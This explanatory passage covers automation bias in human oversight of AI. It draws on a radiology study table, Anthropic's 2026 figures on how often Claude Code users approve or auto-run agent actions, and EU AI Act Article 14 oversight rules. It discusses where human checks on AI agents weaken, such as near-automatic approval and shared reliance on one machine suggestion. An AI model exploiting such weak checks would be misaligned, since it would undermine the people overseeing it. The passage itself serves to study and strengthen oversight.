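| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These results are strong evidence of automation bias. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Software used in hospitals should make fewer mistakes than the software in this study, which would give radiologists less reason to doubt it.

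AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, and they often ask a person to approve their actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so that figure alone does not show that users checked carelessly. A researcher would need to know how many harmful requests users approved to measure how well they check.

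Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead, which is sensible if they notice it in time. The difference may also arise because the people who kept using the agent were those it served best.

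Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Article also generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately. A second person can catch a colleague's slip, but both can accept a wrong match if they start from the same machine suggestion.
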